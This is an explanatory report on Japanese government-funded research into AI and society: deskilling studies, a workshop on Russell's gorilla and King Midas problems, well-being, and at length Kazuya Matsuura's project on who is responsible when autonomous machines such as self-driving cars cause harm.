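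Wesugi's paper is mostly conceptual and its examples are physical devices, but later studies have measured the effect with AI. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It compared 795 examinations done without AI before the introduction with 648 done without AI afterwards. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so differences between patients or in workload may explain part of the fall. The result is still a warning for Suzuki's medical example, because a doctor who gets worse at reading images also gets worse at checking the AI.

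*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Students whose chatbot gave hints prepared with teachers scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as the students without AI in the exam. The hints largely prevented the harm, as Wesugi's approach would predict, but they did not make students better at working unaided. Lara and Deckers hope a Socratic assistant would bring that kind of improvement to moral reasoning.

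### Gorillas and King Midas

In July 2021 the project held an online workshop on the risks of designing AI, with about 25 participants. It started from two problems that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had made well known. The gorilla problem is that people may lose control of their future to machines more intelligent than they are, just as the fate of gorillas now depends on humans. The King Midas problem is that a machine may do exactly what people asked for, with terrible results, as when Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and his food turned to gold too.

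Ryo Saegusa of the Kanagawa Institute of Technology spoke about the risks and rewards of living with AI from a developer's point of view. The philosopher Kiyotaka Naoe of Tohoku University discussed multistability, the idea that a technology has no single fixed use. Satellite positioning, for example, began as a military system and now guides drivers and hikers. Someya's group concluded from this that the relationship a designer plans between people and a machine is unlikely to last. This makes the Midas problem worse, because even a well-chosen goal may go wrong once people use the machine in a way nobody foresaw.

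### Well-being

Suzuki came to see all these questions as part of a larger one: whether information technology makes people's lives better. More ability does not guarantee this. A nudge agent, for example, can overwhelm a person with options. In December 2020 he gave a talk on the subject at a conference on stress at work. Its title wrote the Japanese word for "labour" with the character for "cheerful".

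The joint workshop with Matsuura's project took place online on 23 January 2021, with about 30 participants. Uehara, who had just published a book of exercises in critical and scientific thinking, spoke alongside Matsuura, Nobuhara and Junji Watanabe, a researcher at the telecommunications company NTT. They discussed how the ability to think well relates to living well, and whether technology could support both. In March, Tachibana, Uehara and Nakazawa held a public workshop on well-being in the age of AI, which 20 people attended.

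Suzuki then expanded the January discussion into a special feature in issue 11 of *国際哲学研究* ("International Philosophical Studies"), a journal from Matsuura's university, Toyo. The feature contained five articles, including one by Uehara, and a conversation between Watanabe and Suzuki.

The project's main positive finding was the modest one that technology may improve well-being, for example by helping people feel close to others who are far away. Suzuki was more definite that philosophers had mostly analysed what well-being is and had paid too little attention to what increases it, while specialists in AI ethics had dealt with particular problems one at a time. In the 2020 annual report, Suzuki adds that existing theories of well-being are not enough for deciding what a society with advanced information technology should look like, and that people also need a framework for debating which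 values matter most. He has pursued this in a joint project between HITE and another JST-funded group, which works on technology that connects the brain with AI.

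## Who is responsible when an autonomous machine causes harm?

If a person's bad judgement injures someone, we naturally blame that person. If a self-driving car injures someone, the developer or the user might be to blame, and some people might blame the car itself. Kazuya Matsuura first studied this problem in a short planning study for HITE, which JST's *Consideration and suggestion on the concept of "responsibility"* outlines. The full project, separate from Suzuki's, ran from October 2017 to March 2021. JST's *Consideration on the concept of "responsibility" between autonomous machines and citizenries* gives the project's official English title and its aim of developing a concept of responsibility that could persuade non-specialists.

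Matsuura is a specialist in Aristotle's natural philosophy, and his interest in responsibility began with the word. In the JST interview *Developing a Philosophy of 'Responsibility' for the Information Society* (2018), he explains that ancient Greek has no exact equivalent. The nearest word is *aitia*, usually translated as "cause", though some scholars now use "explanatory factor". Colleagues who study Indian philosophy told him that it has no corresponding word either, and that Indian philosophers tend to trace events to karma from a previous life. The Japanese word covers both a duty to explain oneself and a samurai's readiness to die out of loyalty. Matsuura thought that if the concept has varied this much, people might be able to adapt it to new machines.

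The project had 18 members in three groups. Matsuura led the philosophers, who included specialists in Indian and French philosophy and in the history of Japanese ethics. Junji Nishino of the University of Electro-Communications led the information technology group, which told the others what current machines could do. Koki Arai, a professor of business at Kyoritsu Women's University, led the group on social institutions, which studied the law and public attitudes. The groups first studied ownership, retribution, causation and explanation, and emotion and the body, and then responsibility.

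### Who owes what to whom?

In his final report on the project, *自律機械と市民をつなぐ責任概念の策定*, Matsuura (松浦) analyses responsibility as a four-place relation in which someone owes something to someone in return for something. The last row of this table shows where a self-driving car creates a problem.

| Who owes | To whom | What | In return for what |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer | A business | Money | A service |
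| A company | The victims of its pollution | Compensation | The pollution |
| A company | The state | An explanation and a plan to improve | The pollution |
| ? | An injured cyclist | Compensation | A crash |

Ideas of justice connect the last two columns. Paying for a service is fair exchange, while going to prison for theft is retribution or repair, and cultures differ on what counts as a fitting return. The debtor must also be able to provide what is owed, so a doctor cannot owe a dead patient's family the patient's life. For similar reasons, Matsuura thinks it is unproductive to treat animals, imaginary people or people from the past as debtors. He leaves machines for a separate argument.

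The debtor is usually whoever caused the event. Matsuura adds that responsibility, unlike causation, implies that the event was bad for someone. This condition doesn't fit his example of the customer, who owes money for something good. The analysis works better as an account of obligations in general, with blame as a special case.

People normally rely on a belief in free will to decide who owes compensation for an accident. Any accident has a long chain of causes. A driver may have braked late because she was tired, and been tired because her baby cried all night. If she freely decided to drive, people can stop tracing the causes at that decision and hold her responsible for the crash. Modern political thought also holds that people have a natural right to own property, so she can be expected to have something to pay with.

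In a discussion from November 2017, printed in a JST booklet, Matsuura links this way of thinking to the "principle of alternative possibility", the idea that we can blame people only if they could have acted differently. He describes the concept of responsibility as a product of modern Western philosophy. In ancient Greece or Rome, by contrast, when a slave committed a crime, the master had to pay for failing to manage the slave.

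### When people and machines act together

An autonomous machine responds differently to different situations, which makes its movements look like actions. When a person uses one, the result is a joint action, and it is hard to say whose decision caused it. The cause of a crash might lie with the occupant or with someone at the manufacturer, such as a designer or programmer. Matsuura notes that manufacturers could avoid the problem by not building such machines.

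The people involved may not know who is responsible. In the same discussion, Takako Yoshida, who studied the brain and machines at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, said that people wearing a robot that adds power to their movements come to feel, under certain conditions, that the robot is part of their body and that they alone are in control. They may then feel responsible for a fault in the machine. Other wearers may blame the machine for something they did themselves, and an observer can't easily tell whether they are lying.

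Tatsuhiko Inatani, a criminal law scholar at Kyoto University who also took part, later led a HITE project on the legal side of the problem. In his final report, he argues that modern law recognises only subjects, who control things, and objects, which they control. The law can therefore require users to resist the machine's influence, even when they aren't aware of it, or require designers to predict every effect the machine will have on its users. He thinks that both requirements are impossible to meet and that enforcing them with criminal penalties would discourage people from making or using the machines.

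The need for a new concept of responsibility is less obvious in other areas of law. Matsuura's social institutions group studied shops whose pricing programs settle on high prices together, although no one has agreed to fix them. It concluded that existing competition law could deal with this to some extent if lawyers reconsidered what counts as an agreement and when a firm is liable for failing to act. Many countries also make manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without proof that anyone was careless. Matsuura's objection to free will is therefore stronger for blame and punishment than for compensation.

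### From free will to character

Matsuura provisionally proposes looking at the character and tendencies of whatever caused the accident, instead of searching for somebody's free decision. He sees two main advantages. The first is that machines and companies can have tendencies too, and perhaps so can a person and a machine acting together. The second is that every culture has some idea of good character, so the proposal could accommodate many views of human beings. He also thinks it would be easier for engineers to give machines desirable tendencies than human abilities.

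In a hypothetical crash, a self-driving car brakes late on a wet evening and breaks a cyclist's leg. Its occupant was reading, as the manual allows. The car learned to drive from recordings of earlier journeys, so no programmer wrote a rule telling it to brake at that moment.

On the free-will account, investigators look for someone who could have chosen differently. The occupant chose to switch the system on but had no duty to watch the road. The engineers chose the training method but not how the car responded. A manager approved the car for sale after good test results. Each decision contributed to the crash, but none of these people is obviously the one responsible.

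On the character account, investigators look at how the car usually behaves. Suppose cars of this model brake late once in every 50 encounters with a cyclist in heavy rain, and once in every 1,000 in dry weather. The model has a dangerous tendency, regardless of what anyone intended. The investigators would also ask whether the company habitually releases software without testing it in bad weather, which could make the company reckless even if no single employee made a reckless decision.

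This diagnosis is more useful and shows the company what to fix, but it does not determine who pays. The car has the bad tendency but no money. The company could pay, but Matsuura gives no rule for when it must answer for the car's character, how bad a tendency has to be, or how several parties should share the cost. If the car and the company were both careful and the crash was bad luck, the cyclist would still have a broken leg, but there would be no bad character to blame. A rule like the ancient one about masters and slaves would determine who pays, but it would not rely on the idea of character.

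The proposal is also risky for people. If a habitually careless driver has an unavoidable crash while driving carefully, judging them by character could mean blaming them for the kind of person they are, even though they did nothing wrong. The older view protects people from this, and Matsuura does not explain what would replace that protection.

### Why a "downgrade"?

Matsuura expects critics to say that this would downgrade the modern view of the human being, because it gives up the idea of the free, rational individual. He agrees that it would and recommends doing so, at least as a new starting point.

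His main reason is that philosophers keep connecting two concepts after the meaning of one has changed. Writers on robot ethics sometimes argue that a machine with autonomy is a moral agent, and by autonomy they mostly mean that it moves by itself without outside influence. The connection between autonomy and moral agency comes from Kant, for whom people are autonomous when they obey a law that they have examined by reason and found valid. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous in the robot-ethics sense but not in Kant's.

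Matsuura is right that the argument from autonomy to moral agency fails if "autonomy" changes its meaning halfway through. But this does not show that anyone needs to give up the modern view. A follower of Kant could keep the original definition and conclude that vacuum cleaners and self-driving cars are not moral agents. To justify the downgrade, Matsuura must also show that the modern view can't deal with joint actions, and whether that is true depends on how far the law can be adapted to cover them.

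He admits the proposal would be hard to put into practice, since modern institutions and most robot ethics assume the view he wants to abandon. He also concedes that the project hardly achieved one of its other aims, which was to provide a basis for laws and codes of conduct on autonomous machines.

### Can a machine be an agent, or own anything?

The character account works only if it makes sense to judge a machine. In the project's annual report for fiscal 2019, Matsuura writes that agency can be defined to include artefacts without being arbitrary, and that a machine that learns could well count as an agent. But to judge it morally, people might have to separate moral evaluation from moral responsibility. They already do something similar with animals. A postman can call a dog vicious without holding it morally responsible.

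The group found a similar distinction in the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who defined freedom as the absence of external obstacles. A machine could be free in that sense, but for Hobbes responsibility also depends on a legal system that people create by agreement. A free machine would therefore be responsible only if that system included it.

Matsuura also noticed that people's expectations are inconsistent. They accept that causes often only make their effects more likely, but they expect a machine to do the same thing every time. He argues that if a machine's behaviour is a matter of probability, it is unfair to judge it by one output. People should look at its conduct over a long period, as virtue ethics does with a person. This is the best argument for the character proposal, because a record of thousands of stops is much better evidence of how a car behaves than a single late stop.

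Ownership matters because a debtor with no property cannot pay compensation. The philosophers compared several traditions and found most of them unfavourable to machines:

- For Kant, only moral subjects may own things, and being one requires relations with equals, which a machine does not have with people.
- For Aristotle, a society begins with sharing what its members need to survive, such as food. People and machines can hardly share a meal.
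- Japanese Buddhist thought regards owning things as bad in itself, so a machine that owned things would be no improvement.
- Jain monks and nuns vow to own nothing. From this point of view, a machine's lack of any need for possessions might be one of its merits.

Modern European philosophers from Locke to Levinas have tried to justify ownership through what people do with their bodies. The group therefore thought a machine could hardly have a natural right to property, though the law might still give it a legal one. A legislature could attach a fund to a car to pay for harm it causes, much as it lets companies hold money, but this might not satisfy an injured cyclist's sense of justice.

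Money might not be enough. Matsuura describes a culture in which people forgive a wrong only if the wrongdoer feels remorse. A machine without emotions could not feel remorse, so someone would have to feel it in the machine's place. He regards this as one kind of "care" that people may have to provide for machines.

### Whom do people blame?

The project tested its ideas on the public through talks, discussions and a mock trial. The trial took place on 17 November 2018 at Shumei University, east of Tokyo. Participants watched a video of an imagined self-driving car accident, heard a lawyer explain the law and its limits, and filled in a questionnaire. They tended to hold the maker or the occupant responsible, and seldom thought of blaming the machine. Matsuura contrasts them with legal thinkers who were considering rights and responsibilities for machines.

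The evidence is limited. The annual report for fiscal 2018 puts attendance at 30 but gives neither the number of completed questionnaires nor a breakdown of the answers. People who attend a symposium on responsibility and machines are also unlikely to be typical of the public. Matsuura himself had warned in the 2017 discussion that the results of consulting the public depend on whose opinions one collects.

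A later experiment by Minoru Asada's group at Osaka University, part of Inatani's project, supports the same conclusion. Participants played a repeated game for money against a person, a robot or a computer, and the game was rigged so that they always lost. Participants blamed the opponent more when it was a person, and it made no difference whether a machine opponent was a robot or a computer. The researchers suggest that people had expected a human opponent to give way sometimes but had not expected this of a machine.

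These results pose a problem for the part of Matsuura's proposal that gives cars a character of their own. If people rarely blame machines, they may not find this part convincing. Judging the maker by its character would be closer to what they already think.

Asada's group also worked with Cardiff University on an online survey about self-driving car crashes. British respondents traced a crash to a few fairly clear causes and blamed people relatively little, while Japanese respondents also included less clear causes and assigned more blame overall. The survey supports Matsuura's view that ideas of responsibility differ between cultures, and is probably better evidence for it than the mock trial.

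In the project's 2019 conversations with citizens, the citizens talked about the victim's pain and about compensation, while legal experts were more concerned with keeping society in order. The character proposal has least to offer on compensation, one of the citizens' main concerns.

### The evaluation and later work

JST published its evaluation in April 2021 and concluded that the project had produced limited results, the same overall verdict that Suzuki's project received a year later. JST found the work highly original because most AI ethics takes modern Western philosophy for granted. It also credited Matsuura with bringing in scholars of Greek, Indian, Japanese and French thought who seldom joined such research, and rated the project's contribution to HITE as a whole very highly.

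But the evaluators thought the new concept lacked detail and needed testing, and they could not tell whether the team had properly debated it internally. They also found it hard to connect the concept to practical matters such as damages. Matsuura had not explained in plain terms why a downgrade was necessary, which was a serious weakness in a project that wanted to persuade ordinary citizens. They suspected that evaluators from outside philosophy had missed the point.

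The project's book, *ロボットをソーシャル化する* ("Socialising Robots"), had come out in January 2021, with ten chapters by members of all three groups. It opens with what AI cannot do, and in another chapter Matsuura asks whether people are making slaves. The book mostly covers the first half of the research, so it did not fill the gap that the evaluators found. Matsuura left three topics for later publications: causation, emotion and who can be responsible.

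The evaluators hoped the work would continue partly through Inatani's project, which ran from January 2020 to September 2023. In the summer of 2020, Inatani had already told Matsuura's team about a court case over a Tesla crash, and specialists in six traditions of thought had responded with older ideas of responsibility, some of which do not require free will.

Inatani's project added an experimental reason to doubt that a human supervisor can always be held responsible. People tend to overlook things that rarely appear, so the better a machine performs, the harder it is for its user to catch the occasional failure. A law that blames a vehicle's occupant for not stepping in may therefore require people to respond when they are least able to.

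Inatani also had more influence on policy. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry drew on his work in its *Governance Innovation* reports, which recommend "agile governance", meaning that regulators keep revising rules, penalties and liability together as technology changes. The Digital Agency later adopted this as one of its principles. But he did not manage to build a precise model for predicting the effects of particular policies, partly because the pandemic disrupted the experiments.

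Other philosophers have continued to work on the problem. In *Transformation of the Concept of Responsibility in Human-Artifacts Networks*, Naoe (2025) argues that the traditional idea of autonomy assumes people can predict and control the results of their actions. Networks of people and artefacts go beyond that control, which creates a "responsibility gap".

Matsuura returned to the subject in *人工知能の非「知能」的要素と社会的疑義* ("The non-'intelligent' elements of AI and social doubts"), an undated workshop abstract, probably from 2025. Matsuura argues that nobody can usefully answer whether AI is responsible by looking only at its intelligence. The answer also depends on AI's structure and physical nature, which give people reasons to doubt that it can replace human beings.

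The four-place analysis suggests that a debtor must be able to hand over what it owes, which intelligence does not guarantee. If a court sentenced a driving program to prison, for example, it would have to decide which of thousands of identical copies to lock up, and it is unclear what any of them would lose.
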